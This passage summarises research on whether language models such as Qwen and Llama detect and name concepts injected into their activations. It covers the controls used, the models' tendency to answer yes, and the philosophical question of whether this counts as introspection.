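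When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" about three-quarters of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple". If the models had partial access to the content, one would expect their wrong answers to be related to it, such as "river" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without identifying what it is.

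The researchers tested this by making the model appear to have said the injected word, such as "bread", before the question. This improved Qwen's ability to name the concept much more than its ability to detect an injection. When they stopped the injection before the model began its answer, the model named the concept far less often. They infer that the model answers correctly largely because the injection makes it more likely to talk about the concept in any case.

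Even the detection needs controls, because at many layers the injection made Qwen about as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself. At one of the layers where the effect was more specific to Qwen itself, 29 per cent of answers still affirmed that it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than the rate for its own injected thoughts, so Lederman and Mahowald think some detection is genuine. But much of the apparent detection may be a general tendency to answer yes to strange questions.

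The evidence on content is mixed. Lederman and Mahowald report that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) found signs of a mechanism sensitive to what was injected, but they object that the method does not clearly separate recognising a concept from being made more likely to mention it. Lederman and Mahowald's own measurements also suggest that the models' final answers understate detection. Even when Qwen and Llama answered no, their middle layers often favoured "yes" far more than they did without an injection, and later layers suppressed that answer.

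Lederman and Mahowald are willing to call the detection introspection, and compare it with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people often lack access to the causes of their judgements and give a plausible explanation instead. The detection may meet Lindsey's conditions for introspection, but a correct name that comes only from the injection does not. Lindsey's last condition is open to question, though. The judgements that Burge describes contain the thoughts they are about, so they need not meet it. A model's report might be similar if the injected state supplies the word "bread", although the word may not express a judgement about the model's own state, since the injection also makes the model more likely to mention bread in answer to other questions.
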